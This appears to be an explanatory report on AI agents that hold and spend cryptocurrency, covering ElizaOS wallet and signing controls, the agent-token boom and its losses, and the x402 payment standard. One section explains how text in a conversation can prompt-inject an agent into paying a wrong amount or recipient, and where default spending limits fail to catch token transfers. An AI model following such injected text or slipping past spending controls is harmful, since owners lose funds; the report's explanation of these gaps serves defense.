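# AI agents that hold and spend cryptocurrency: investment, risks and oversight

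## How software holds and spends money on a blockchain

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Some agents have tools that control cryptocurrency, so they can pay for a service, trade tokens or publish a program that holds money. In some set-ups, nobody approves the individual transactions. Developers have released such agents in large numbers since late 2024. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, searched a token-price site and a venture-funding database for crypto projects tagged as AI. They classed 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents, based on how the projects presented themselves, but it is much less clear how many of those act on their own.

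Cryptocurrency is attractive for AI agents partly because software can create a blockchain account by generating a random number, whereas a bank opens accounts for people and companies it has identified. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, name the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration as one feature that makes crypto relevant to AI. They also criticize the industry for showing that agent payments are feasible without showing, in numbers, that crypto serves agents better than conventional payment systems. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, list several products that already let agents buy things through card networks and bank accounts.

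### Keys, wallets and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update by a shared procedure, so no single operator decides what goes into it. "On-chain" describes whatever the ledger records or executes. On Ethereum, whose rules many other networks share, an ordinary user account starts from a private key, which is a secret 32-byte random number. Software computes a public key from the private key, takes a hash of the public key (a short fingerprint of the data) and uses the last 20 bytes of the hash as the account's address. Reversing this calculation is infeasible, so the owner can publish the address without exposing the private key. To spend, the owner's software signs a transaction with the private key, and every computer on the network can check that the signature matches the account. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported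 that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show that wallet signatures are affected.

Whoever has an account's private key controls its funds. The ethereum.org page *Ethereum accounts* states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the key a bearer asset and contrasts it with the access keys that ordinary web services issue, which the service can restrict to certain uses or revoke. Nobody can revoke a private key, so an owner who suspects a leak has to move the money to a new account before a thief takes it.

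A wallet is software or a contract that lets someone use keys to hold and send assets. An agent's wallet can be very simple. The one built into ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, keeps private keys in the running program's memory and in a configuration file that only the file's owner can read, according to the ElizaOS *Wallet & Crypto* guide.

Ethereum's other type of account has no private key and belongs to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold assets and move them by fixed rules. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and on Ethereum it is a smart contract. Someone who owns 5 USDC, the dollar stablecoin issued by the US company Circle, has a balance of 5 in a table inside the USDC contract. To pay someone in USDC, the owner has the contract reduce their balance and increase the recipient's by the same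 amount.

### One payment of 5 USDC

ElizaOS has no on-chain functions in its core. Developers add them from a registry of more than 90 optional plugins, as Yu and colleagues describe. If a user asks an agent without a wallet plugin to send 5 USDC on Ethereum, the agent can discuss the payment but can't make it. Developers who do add a wallet can limit potential losses by funding it with very little.

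When the message arrives, the framework first checks whether the agent should respond. ElizaOS always answers direct messages, but in a group channel someone may have muted the agent. Components called providers then gather context, such as recent messages, wallet balances and token prices, and the framework adds it to the model's prompt. The model's output names one or more actions, ElizaOS's version of tool calls. Here the model should name the transfer action.

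ElizaOS's *Developer Guide* includes sample code for the next steps. The transfer action prompts the model again to extract the amount, recipient, token and chain from the recent messages and wallet information. Ordinary code then checks that the recipient's address is correctly formatted and executes the transfer. This check catches garbled text but not a correctly formatted address that belongs to the wrong person. Because the model takes the amount and address from the conversation, other text in the conversation can affect them. This is one way to carry out prompt injection, in which a model treats input text as an instruction from its owner.

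The code of ElizaOS's EVM plugin has no step where the agent asks the user to confirm a transfer. In ElizaOS's sample dialogues, a user requests a transfer of 0.1 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and the agent replies that it will send it "right away". ElizaOS's *EVM Plugin* page states that the plugin imposes no spending limits and that "any action the LLM selects will execute". The model might decline a suspicious request, but its output can vary between runs, and nothing in the code requires it to refuse.

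The software now has to build a transaction to send 5 USDC. The "to" field holds the address of the USDC contract, and the "value" field, which counts ether, holds zero. The recipient and amount are in a separate data field, which matters for spending controls. They come after a four-byte code that selects the contract's transfer function. The contract counts USDC in millionths, so the amount appears as 5,000,000. The transaction also includes a serial number, called a nonce, and the maximum fee the sender will pay.

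The best place to stop a payment is at signing, because an unsigned transaction can't move money. ElizaOS offers a signing service that keeps keys away from sandboxed agent code. The agent submits an unsigned transaction, and the service checks that the owner allows its network and contract and that it stays within limits on the amount of ether and the number of transactions. By default, ElizaOS allows at most 0.1 ether per transaction, 10 transactions an hour and 50 a day. Transactions above 0.01 ether wait in a queue and expire unless a person approves them within five minutes.

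These defaults would not catch the payment in question, because the cap and the approval threshold both apply to the ether value, which is zero in a USDC transfer of any size. A list of approved contracts does not help much either, since the transaction calls the USDC contract whoever receives the money. Under the documented rules, an owner could block USDC transfers entirely or require approval for every transaction, but could not set a limit in dollars. ElizaOS's developers have been rebuilding this part. The notes to a June 2026 beta version of their new wallet plugin describe transfers as "always policy-checked" and list the approval queue as one phase of the work. Smart accounts, which are wallets run by a contract, can enforce spending rules on-chain instead.

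Once signed, the transaction goes out to the network and joins a pool of pending ones. *Transactions*, also on ethereum.org, describes how a validator (one of the computers that assemble the ledger) then includes it in a block. The block later becomes "justified" and then "finalized", after which changing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. While the transaction is still pending, the owner has a last chance to stop it by signing a harmless transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee. The network executes only one transaction per account with a given nonce, so the original is cancelled if a validator includes the replacement first.

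When a validator includes the payment in a block, the USDC contract runs. If the agent's account has at least 5 USDC and Circle has blocked neither party, the contract subtracts 5 from the agent's balance and adds 5 to the recipient's. The network also checks the payment's signature, but neither it nor the contract can check whether the user wanted the payment or whether the model misread the request.

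In ElizaOS, the transfer action returns the transaction's hash, an identifier that anyone can use to look up the result. The network produces this hash when the transaction is submitted, so it does not prove that the payment went through. Evaluators then extract facts from the exchange and update the agent's memory. Because they run after the action, they can influence the next payment but cannot act as a safety check on the current one, as their name might suggest.

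### Fees

Every transaction incurs a network fee, called gas, which the sender pays in ether on Ethereum. An agent that holds only USDC therefore cannot pay the fee to send it. Circle tells developers to fund the sending wallet with both USDC and ether. In x402, a standard for charging software for individual web requests, a service called a facilitator covers the fee instead.

The fee is the amount of computation multiplied by a price. *Transactions* gives the example of a plain transfer of ether, which uses 21,000 units of gas and, at a price of 200 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, costs 0.0042 ether. That is more than 5 dollars whenever ether trades above about 1,190 dollars, and a token transfer needs more gas because it runs contract code. Gas prices swing widely and are often far lower, but fees like this are why small, frequent payments tend to happen on cheaper networks built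 on top of Ethereum, such as Base. Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle* explains that the sender pays nothing for a transaction that never reaches a block, but pays the fee for one that does, even if the contract call fails.

### Four properties, and where they give out

Marino and Juels argue that a few technical properties make giving an AI agent cryptocurrency different from giving it a company card. These properties are real, but each has exceptions that affect how much control people keep.

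A bank can halt a payment or freeze an account, but a blockchain has no equivalent institution. In principle, the network stays open to a user even if some validators are hostile. Chains are less consistent in practice. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage while other chains have had repeated ones, and that many projects are decentralized in name only. Companies can also act as gatekeepers. Exchanges that swap crypto for ordinary money often have to check their customers' identities, and a company that stores keys for its customers can refuse to use them.

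Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins that others hold. Circle, for example, can block an address from sending or receiving its stablecoins on every blockchain where it issues them, which freezes the address's whole balance of those coins. US law now assumes that issuers have this power. Under the GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law (*119th Congress Public Law 27*), a "lawful order" includes one that requires an issuer to seize, freeze or burn its coins or prevent their transfer. The Senate Banking Committee said in a fact sheet, written before the bill passed, that issuers would have to maintain the technical ability to comply.

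Circle can freeze USDC, the coin it issues, but may not do so in time. About $230 million in USDC stolen from the crypto trading platform Drift in 2026 moved without being frozen, according to a crypto trade press report, *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (Adejumo, 2026). An issuer can also freeze only its own coin, so Circle cannot freeze the funds of an agent or thief that has already swapped USDC for ether.

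**Irreversibility.** Nobody can undo a finalized transfer on a blockchain, whereas a bank can often reverse a payment sent to the wrong recipient. In practice, the sender has to ask for the money back. A freeze by the coin's issuer can stop stolen coins from being moved again, but it doesn't reverse the original payment.

Blockchain payments are pseudonymous, meaning that anyone can see the addresses and amounts on the ledger but it does not show names. This is weaker than anonymity, because once an exchange links an address to a customer, investigators can trace payments to and from that address. Marino and Juels point out ways around this, including exchanges with lax identity checks and mixers, which pool many users' funds to hide who paid whom. They add that the ledger does not show whether a person or a program controls an address, which is a difficulty specific to agents.

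**Automatic execution.** A smart contract pays out when its conditions are met, even if its author has since changed their mind about them. By default, nobody can delete a contract, according to ethereum.org's *Introduction to smart contracts*. A contract runs only when a transaction calls it, so some person or program has to keep sending transactions and paying the fees. Developers can make a contract changeable by having it forward its calls to a second contract that an administrator can replace. USDC works this way, and Adejumo notes that Circle made the contract both upgradeable and pausable.

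### How much authority the agent has

The 5 USDC payment went through because the agent's software could sign the transaction by itself, which many agents cannot do. In a survey of the field, Algithami sorts integrations into patterns ranging from read-only analysis to autonomous signing. These patterns imply four levels of authority.

| Level | Who signs | What can stop an unwanted payment |
|---|---|---|
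| Advises | The owner, using a separate wallet | The owner ignores the advice |
| Prepares transactions for approval | The owner, on a transaction the agent drafted | The owner refuses |
| Signs within limits | The agent's wallet, inside preset rules | The rules, and often a person for exceptions |
| Signs freely | The agent's wallet, for whatever the model selects | An empty wallet, or a control outside the agent such as an issuer's freeze |

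TrueNorth, a trading assistant that Yu and colleagues examined, belongs on the second level because it suggests trades and can help execute them through the user's wallet, but the user must approve them. Approval offers less protection if the user cannot tell what the transaction does. The transaction's data field is a string of hexadecimal digits. Wallet developers call approving it unread "blind signing", and they are working on a standard that would translate the digits into a plain sentence.

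On the third level, the wallet maker MetaMask offers agents a mode that pauses when a transaction breaks the owner's policy or looks suspicious, and asks the owner to approve or reject it by phone notification or email. An ElizaOS agent could sit on the third level or the fourth, depending on whether it uses the signing service with a sensible policy or the plugin that imposes no limits. Two agents built on the same framework and model can therefore differ greatly in how much they could lose.

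An agent's authority to sign transactions is also separate from its ability to start them on its own. The agent in the example signed freely but did nothing until a person told it to. ElizaOS can run scheduled and repeating tasks too, so the same wallet could make payments with nobody in the conversation. That is closer to what people usually mean by an autonomous agent, but having a wallet does not show that an agent works this way. Yu and colleagues examined 10 prominent projects as they stood in November 2025 and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. Four of the 10 had public wallet addresses, but even for those the researchers could not determine whether software had initiated the trades or a person had signed them by hand, because the ledger records a valid signature either way.

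In interviews, the team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents, likewise said that most agents on it were basic connections to outside services and that there were "not a ton" with advanced execution. This is one team's view at one time, and models have improved considerably since. Still, it suggests that in 2025 many of the wallets advertised as belonging to autonomous agents had a person involved in running them.

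## Agent tokens: why investors bought them and what they earned

An agent token is a tradable token marketed as linked to an AI agent. It need not give its owner any claim on the agent's assets or income. From late 2024, these tokens let the public bet on AI agents in crypto, and developers raised money by selling them. Yu and colleagues put the tokens' combined value at more than $3 billion at its peak. By February 2026, about 62% of the wallets they tracked had lost money, though often very little. The median holder of the largest token was down about $4.

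### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The boom began with a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it on X in spring 2024 to post shock humor and musings about existence, as Helm reported in The Information. It had a few dozen followers until it was noticed by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. In July 2024 he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted, which belonged to a wallet Ayrey had set up. Yu and colleagues class this as private investment, but Andreessen called it a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant", according to DL News.

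On October 10, 2024, somebody launched a token called GOAT, themed on one of Truth Terminal's running jokes, and the bot endorsed it. GOAT was a memecoin, a token that people trade for its joke or theme, with no business behind it. Its creator used Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that about a week later, GOAT's market capitalization (the price times the number of tokens) was just under $300 million and the bot's public wallet held more than $500,000. A Blockworks timeline, *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, puts GOAT's market capitalization at $450 million.

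Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reported that the bot had only promoted GOAT, although many traders believed it had created the coin and made itself rich. Ayrey admitted that the bot ran semi-autonomously and often relied on human discretion. Andreessen said he owned no GOAT. The coin could have risen in the same way even if the bot had never held a key or made a trade, because traders were paying for the attention around it.

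### ai16z

Two weeks after GOAT's launch, the developer Shaw Walters started ai16z, named as a play on a16z. It looked more like an investment than GOAT did. Walters planned a fund run by an agent that was modeled on Andreessen's writings and would take tips from the fund's token holders. The agent would calculate how much it would have made by following each person's tips, then give more weight to people with good records and large holdings.

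Walters raised about $75,000 worth of SOL, Solana's own currency, on the website daos.fun. Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun* describes the process. The site approved each fund's creator, who had a week to reach a fundraising target by selling tokens at a fixed price. The creator then controlled the money while the tokens traded freely, so their price could differ greatly from the value of the fund's assets. When the fund expired, after three months to a year, holders could destroy their tokens in exchange for a share of those assets. The creator reportedly kept half of any profit.

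Within days, the token's price moved away from the value of the fund's holdings. According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), the fund held about $1 million, mostly in another of Walters's tokens. After Andreessen posted about the project on X, the token's market capitalization reached $96.6 million and then fell by almost half. The agent wasn't yet trading by itself, and the project promised in its FAQ only that autonomous trades would start "in the near future".

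Yu and colleagues date the token's peak to January 9, 2025, at $2.7 billion. Later that month, after a16z demanded a new name, the project took the name of its software framework, ElizaOS. In October 2025 Walters's company, Eliza Labs, began swapping the old token for a new one. Walters argued that the software had become "production-ready infrastructure" and that the token "needed to evolve", as quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS*. Under the terms announced in ElizaOS (2025), the project would issue ten new tokens for each old one, six to the holder and four to the treasury, the pool of assets in the project's own wallet. A holder of 1% of the old supply would therefore own 0.6% of the new supply. The swap began three days before the fund's original expiry date, when holders should have been able to redeem their tokens for a share of the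 assets. It is unclear whether anyone did.

### How Virtuals Protocol launches a token

Walters ran one fund, whereas Virtuals Protocol runs a platform on which anyone can launch an agent with its own token. Developers had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. Buyers need the platform's currency, VIRTUAL, to buy any agent's token, so each popular launch adds to demand for VIRTUAL.

A new token first trades on a bonding curve, a smart contract that sells tokens at a price that rises with each purchase and buys them back at a price that falls with each sale. Trading can therefore start before there is a market of other buyers and sellers. The creator pays 100 VIRTUAL to open the curve. Once buyers have put in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates" to a pool on an ordinary decentralized exchange such as Uniswap. At the August 2026 price of $0.56 per VIRTUAL (Lincoln, 2026,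 *Virtuals Protocol Price Reaches $0.56 (VIRTUAL)*), those sums come to $56 and about $23,500.

The Korean exchange Coinone says each agent has a fixed supply of a billion tokens and the pool stays locked for 10 years. The lock prevents a creator from draining the pool and leaving holders unable to sell, but it doesn't stop a large holder from selling everything at once.

Virtuals takes a 1% fee on every trade, but accounts differ on who gets it before a token graduates. According to Coinone, the whole fee goes to the platform's treasury until graduation, and the agent's creator gets 70% only afterward. Forkast describes a split before graduation of 70% to the creator and 30% to the platform side. Virtuals and the creators earn more when people trade more, whether or not buyers make money.

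Virtuals' fees fell as the boom faded. DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* records fees of $20.6 million in the last quarter of 2024, $19.5 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $7.0 million in the third. *AI Agent Protocol Virtual Rises 70% Despite Platform Activity Hitting Record Lows* (Bondarev, 2026) reports that Virtuals replaced its single launch format with three in January 2026, for projects at different stages, while the number of new tokens per day was at a record low.

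### The investment case

Promoters of these projects made four claims, which are easy to confuse because the same projects relied on several at once. Some hold up much better than others, and not all of the sound ones give a reason to buy a token.

One argument for agent tokens is that an agent can hold a key even though no bank will give it an account. Virtuals built this into its product by issuing each agent a unique token with an attached account that serves as the agent's wallet. Virtuals earns fees when people trade agents' tokens, so it has a financial interest in the argument. The technical point is correct, but an agent can have a wallet without anyone issuing a tradable token for it. Tiger Research, in a favorable report on Virtuals, acknowledges that separate services already offer wallets and virtual cards.

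Virtuals is also the main example for the claim that commerce between machines will need new payment systems. Its Agent Commerce Protocol lets agents find each other's services and pay through escrow, where a contract holds the money until the work is done. Tiger Research argues that without a shared standard, agents and robots will stay divided by manufacturer. *Virtuals Protocol* (Couture, 2025), written for Fundstrat, a firm that sells research to investors, makes the investment case under the heading "Growing Agentic GDP". Virtuals also has a direct interest in the claim, since users must pay in VIRTUAL each time they call an agent's model, according to Forkast.

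This commerce exists, but it is small. Coin Bureau cites a count of about 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in total agent revenue by October 7, 2026, or roughly $1.80 a job. These figures come from the platform, and nobody has audited them. Virtuals' own fees, which Tiger Research says once came from issuing and trading agent tokens, totaled about $66 million between October 2024 and late 2025. On these numbers, speculation on agents has brought in about 16 times as much as the agents' services.

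Walters made the boldest claim, that an agent could manage capital, and wrote that the goal was to beat Andreessen at what he does best. Walters had created the token that made up most of the fund, and under the reported daos.fun terms a fund's creator kept half the profit. In interviews with Yu and colleagues, however, the ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. They aimed to build a marketplace where people supply private information and agents turn it into trading signals. The Virtuals team likewise said that successful agents had needed trading expertise, and that it helped when founders gave their real names. The researchers approached these two teams directly, so their views may not be typical, but both teams had an incentive to exaggerate their agents' skill, which makes their admissions more credible. Live trading contests between models have since tested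 that skill more directly.

The last claim is that a token lets the public invest early, as venture capitalists do. Jessica (2026) reports that the Virtuals whitepaper describes its tokens as a way to own productive agents and raise capital for them. In its notes on daos.fun, ElizaOS presented the site as opening hedge funds to ordinary people and said that the site kept "intentionally low public visibility to manage regulatory scrutiny". Both projects raised money or earned fees from the tokens they recommended. Coin Bureau warns that owning an agent's token does not automatically mean owning the business, because revenue and voting rights depend on each project's contracts and legal structure.

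The public often bought in late. Aiccelerate, an investment group launched on daos.fun in January 2025, promised to use AI agents to improve on slow-moving venture capital. BeInCrypto lists people from Mechanism Capital, Coinbase Ventures and Delphi Digital among its recruits. According to Coinlive, all of its tokens went to 245 advisers and insiders, who had paid about $175,000 in total. Aranovich and Tikta, in *AInsider Sales*, report that the tokens' market value then rose to $150 million, nearly 1,000 times as much. Some insiders sold at once. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bankless hosts slammed for dumping tokens* reports that the venture arm of the crypto media company Bankless sold 300,000 tokens for $65,300. It had paid about $31 for them. A Bankless host called the sale "an impulsive mistake" and said they had bought the tokens back.

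### What stood behind the tokens

Yu and colleagues found about 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects with a recorded market value on a token-price site. They also used a venture-funding database, which listed 182 AI-tagged ventures that had raised $1.87 billion in 229 rounds between September 2024 and December 2025, or about $8 million a round. Only 52 projects appeared in both sources. Most of the projects build infrastructure such as computing networks, so the $1.87 billion does not measure investment in agents that trade.

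The researchers chose 10 projects to examine closely, based on size and variety. Of the seven that did not trade pooled funds, two put money into passive strategies such as staking, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Some had many supporters but almost no money to manage. AIXBT, a bot on Virtuals that comments on crypto markets, had 421,080 token holders and $3,393 in assets in November 2025.

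The team then compared token values with treasury values for 10 agents whose treasury addresses were public. Only some of these agents were among the first 10. The last column below shows each token's highest market value divided by its treasury's highest value.

| Agent | Platform | Peak token value | Peak treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | ElizaOS | $2.72 billion | $23.0 million | 118 |
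| Aiccelerate | ElizaOS | $275 million | $172,000 | 1,600 |
| Vader AI | Virtuals | $143 million | $27,500 | 5,200 |
| Big PharmAI | ElizaOS | $57.9 million | $695,000 | 83 |
| ICM | ElizaOS | $28.4 million | $153,000 | 186 |
| Axelrod | Virtuals | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
| bAInance Labs | ElizaOS | $7.8 million | $692,000 | 11 |
| TOPKEK | ElizaOS | $2.3 million | $1.4 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | ElizaOS | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 1.0 |
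| Ribbita | Virtuals | $428,000 | $25,300 | 17 |

Dividing ai16z's peak market value of $2,716,989,656 by its treasury of $22,963,939 gives a ratio of about 118, so someone who bought $118 of the token at its peak had at most $1 of treasury behind it. Yu and colleagues write that the ratio exceeded 10,000 for both Vader AI and Axelrod, but by their own figures only Axelrod's did.

These ratios are probably too low for the height of the boom. For nearly all the agents, the treasury peaked days or weeks after the token did, so it was smaller on the day of the token's peak than the table suggests. The treasuries may also have been worth less than their listed values, because they mostly held small, thinly traded tokens whose prices would drop if anyone tried to sell a large amount. One of the largest holdings in ai16z's treasury was ai16z itself.

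The researchers compare these ratios with those of established DeFi protocols, which trade below 1, and listed companies that hold cryptocurrency, which trade at one to three times the value of their assets. The companies are the better comparison because an agent's treasury is the project's own money, while the DeFi ratio divides a protocol's token value by the money customers have deposited with it. A high ratio can also make sense if buyers are valuing a software business and its future fees. Axelrod's treasury held $2,244, so buyers can't have been paying mainly for its portfolio.

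### What token holders earned

To measure profits, Yu and colleagues studied 11 treasuries on Solana and the holders of the matching tokens. They used the seven ElizaOS projects in the table plus Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. They left out Virtuals, the platform with the most launches, because buyers there must first buy VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to link a purchase to one agent.

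The method works from each wallet's balance at the end of each day. If the balance rose, the researchers treated the increase as a purchase at that day's median price, and if it fell, as a sale. They matched sales to the oldest tokens first. A wallet's total profit is the sum of two parts:

total profit = realized profit on tokens sold + (current value of remaining tokens − what they cost)

Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $2, then sells 150 at $1.50. It makes $50 on the first 100 and loses $25 on the next 50, so its realized profit is $25. The remaining 50 tokens cost $100. If the price drops to 10 cents, they are worth $5, an unrealized loss of $95. The wallet is then down $70 overall.

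As of late February 2026, holders had lost a net $191.7 million, while the 11 treasuries showed a combined gain of $34.3 million. Holders made money overall on only two of the 11 tokens, Truth Terminal's (up $24.1 million) and Zerebro's (up $8.4 million). The paper's total of 925,323 holders adds up the holders of each token, so it counts a wallet twice if it held two of the tokens.

Far more money moved between holders than was lost overall. The top 1% of the 259,016 profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion, which implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. This top 1% consists of 2,590 wallets, about 0.3% of all wallets, with average gains of around $700,000 each. The abstract calls them the "top 1% of wallets", but the calculation includes only profitable wallets. The largest single profit was $158.2 million, on ai16z.

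Agent tokens fell 93% on average from their highest prices, with drops ranging from 88% to 99%, while SOL's largest drop over the study period was 54%. The median results are close to zero partly because most people did not buy at the peak and many invested very little. The paper describes the median as negative on every platform, but its table shows exactly $0.00 for Lola and kotopia. It also gives two different peaks for holders' combined gains, $3.85 billion in one passage and $2.4 billion in others. Neither error changes the February 2026 results.

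More seriously, the method cannot distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer. Aiccelerate accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million net loss, an average of $16,614 across 9,982 wallets. But insiders received Aiccelerate tokens for almost nothing. Each Bankless co-host, for example, paid about $950 for 9 million. Bankless's venture arm sold its tokens for an average of 22 cents each. At that price, the method could record a co-host's tokens as a purchase of nearly $2 million, and then as a loss of nearly as much once the price collapsed.

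The same error can hide insiders' profits, since a sale at 22 cents shows no gain if the recorded cost is also 22 cents. The largest profit recorded for any Aiccelerate wallet is $28,900. Bankless's venture arm received more than twice that for tokens that had cost it about $31, though it later bought them back. The $191.7 million is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary buyers lost. The net loss on the 10 tokens other than Aiccelerate is about $26 million. The share of wallets that lost money is a better guide, because a few very large wallets can't distort it much.

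Yu and Sui list Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, as an affiliation, and Zhao lists the blockchain company Ava Labs. Crypto investors have no obvious reason to exaggerate losses on crypto tokens, so these affiliations give little reason to doubt the numbers. They may matter more for how the authors interpret the numbers. The authors compare the pattern of gains to that of Ponzi schemes but call the comparison "descriptive rather than accusatory", and they blame an immature market rather than the platforms' basic model.

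### Why a treasury's profit need not reach holders

The price of a share in an ordinary investment fund usually tracks the value of the fund's assets because investors can redeem the share for its portion of that value. Most agent tokens had no such link, so a holder made money only by selling to someone else at a higher price. That price depended on attention and on how many people were buying.

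Even a right to redeem would not have helped someone who paid far more than the treasury's value. For a buyer who paid $118 for a claim on $1 of ai16z's treasury, the agent's trading skill would have made almost no difference. If the agent had doubled its money, the claim would have been worth $2, and half of the $1 profit might have gone to the fund's creator.

As this would predict, Aiccelerate's treasury made money while its holders lost heavily, and Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders gained. Projects also could not have paid out the $34.3 million treasury gain as cash. Yu and colleagues call it "paper gains", but their method also counts profits on tokens the treasuries had already sold or sent elsewhere. In November 2025 they found only $138,957 under ai16z's management, down from a peak of $23 million.

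Platforms could link tokens to an agent's assets or profits. Yu and colleagues suggest letting holders redeem tokens for the value of the assets behind them, paying out profits in proportion to holdings, or using profits to buy tokens back. Virtuals did little of this in its first year, and DefiLlama lists token holders' net income as zero in every quarter from late 2024 to late 2025.

Some ai16z holders eventually received a share of the treasury through a lawsuit. In April 2026 a buyer filed a proposed class action against Walters, Eliza Labs and others. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the plaintiff alleged that people had been operating the supposedly autonomous agent, and that 40% of the new token supply had gone to insiders, including the team and undisclosed private investors. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford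 to fight it. He settled by giving a group of holders the remaining treasury and other available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The allegations never went to trial. Buyers of Zerebro have also sued, claiming that the advertised technology was missing and that the defendants left with millions of dollars, according to the ABA Journal.

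### Prices and funding in late 2026

Walters called the ElizaOS token "dead" in August 2026, and said the foundation behind it was closing and would not buy tokens back. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* valued the ai16z token at about $305,000, but that figure may cover only old tokens that holders never swapped. Daos.fun had stopped launching funds in April. Its founder said that most users only wanted to speculate, and that fund managers had either sold their own tokens after raising money or used the money to buy those tokens.

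VIRTUAL has held up better, with a market value of about $560 million in August 2026. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) had put it at $500 million to $800 million in May. Trading surged that summer when Virtuals expanded to a blockchain run by the brokerage Robinhood, but weekly fees fell from $918,889 in mid-July to $74,652 by August 10, according to *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It*. Buyers rushed into each new token for a few days and then left, much as they had in 2024.

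AI tokens as a group then fell 29.7% in the 30 days to November 9, about three times as much as Bitcoin (Francis, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). The group is much broader than agent tokens. It includes Bittensor, a network that sells AI computing, which had a market value of $3.4 billion in May, several times that of VIRTUAL.

Venture investors have also been widening their focus. Tomlin (2026) reports in *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk* that in October 2026 a16z dropped "crypto" from the name of its flagship crypto fund, which it now calls a "frontier" fund, though the firm says it will keep investing in crypto. Walters is continuing to work on the open-source agent software and says he will never again attach a token to it.

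## x402: paying for web services one request at a time

Trading in agent tokens has brought in far more money than the services agents sell. x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for a web service one request at a time without opening an account, and it is meant to help the market for such services grow. The US crypto exchange Coinbase developed it with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and launched it in May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, now looks after it.

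The name x402 comes from the numbered codes that web servers return, such as 404 for a missing page. In the 1990s, the web's HTTP standard reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for a payment system that did not exist yet.

### A 5-cent purchase

Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast and finds a service that sells one for 5 cents. The purchase follows the sequence that the blockchain project Abstract lays out in its x402 demo:

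1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server returns code 402 with its terms: the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to move 0.05 USDC from its address to the seller's.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorization attached.
5. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, which checks that it is valid and matches the terms.
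6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the gas.
7. Once the transfer is confirmed, the server returns the forecast and a receipt.

The agent does not need ether, because it never sends a transaction itself. It signs a message containing the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period when the payment is valid, and a one-time number. Anyone can submit that message to the USDC contract, but changing any detail would invalidate the signature, and the contract accepts each one-time number only once. A dishonest facilitator could therefore refuse to submit a payment but could not redirect it. Cloudflare's developer guide adds that the facilitator never holds the funds and that sellers can do without one if they connect to the blockchain themselves.

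Sellers still have to decide when to deliver. Figment's *x402 Facilitator*, a guide for merchants, tells them to check a payment before doing any work and then to settle it. If a seller delivers right after the check, the buyer might empty its account before the transfer goes through. If the seller waits for the transfer, the buyer has paid and has to trust the seller to deliver. The blockchain records the 5-cent payment but not whether the forecast arrived. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) traces security weaknesses to the gap between authorization and settlement.

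### Why cards don't work at this price

Stripe's standard rate for online card payments in the US is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). On a 5-cent forecast, the fee is just over 30 cents, so the seller loses about 25 cents on every sale. The seller would have to charge about 31 cents to cover the fee. Harvey reports in *Who Pays the Agent?* that 76% of x402 payments are below 30 cents. Harvey wrote the report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock in collaboration with Coinbase, Virtuals and the payments blockchain Tempo, all of which have a stake in agent payments.

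Putting a payment on a blockchain also costs money, even though the agent isn't billed for it. Harvey puts the cost at a hundredth of a cent. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates based on gas receipts from Base, the blockchain Coinbase built. They are about 0.10 and 0.26 cents per payment, at least 10 times Harvey's figure. That is still only 2% to 5% of the price of the forecast, but many x402 payments are much smaller. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) puts the median payment on Base in August 2026 at 0.6 cents, with gas costing about a fifth of that. For a payment of a tenth of a cent, gas would cost about as much as the payment itself, or more, which is the same problem cards have with small payments.

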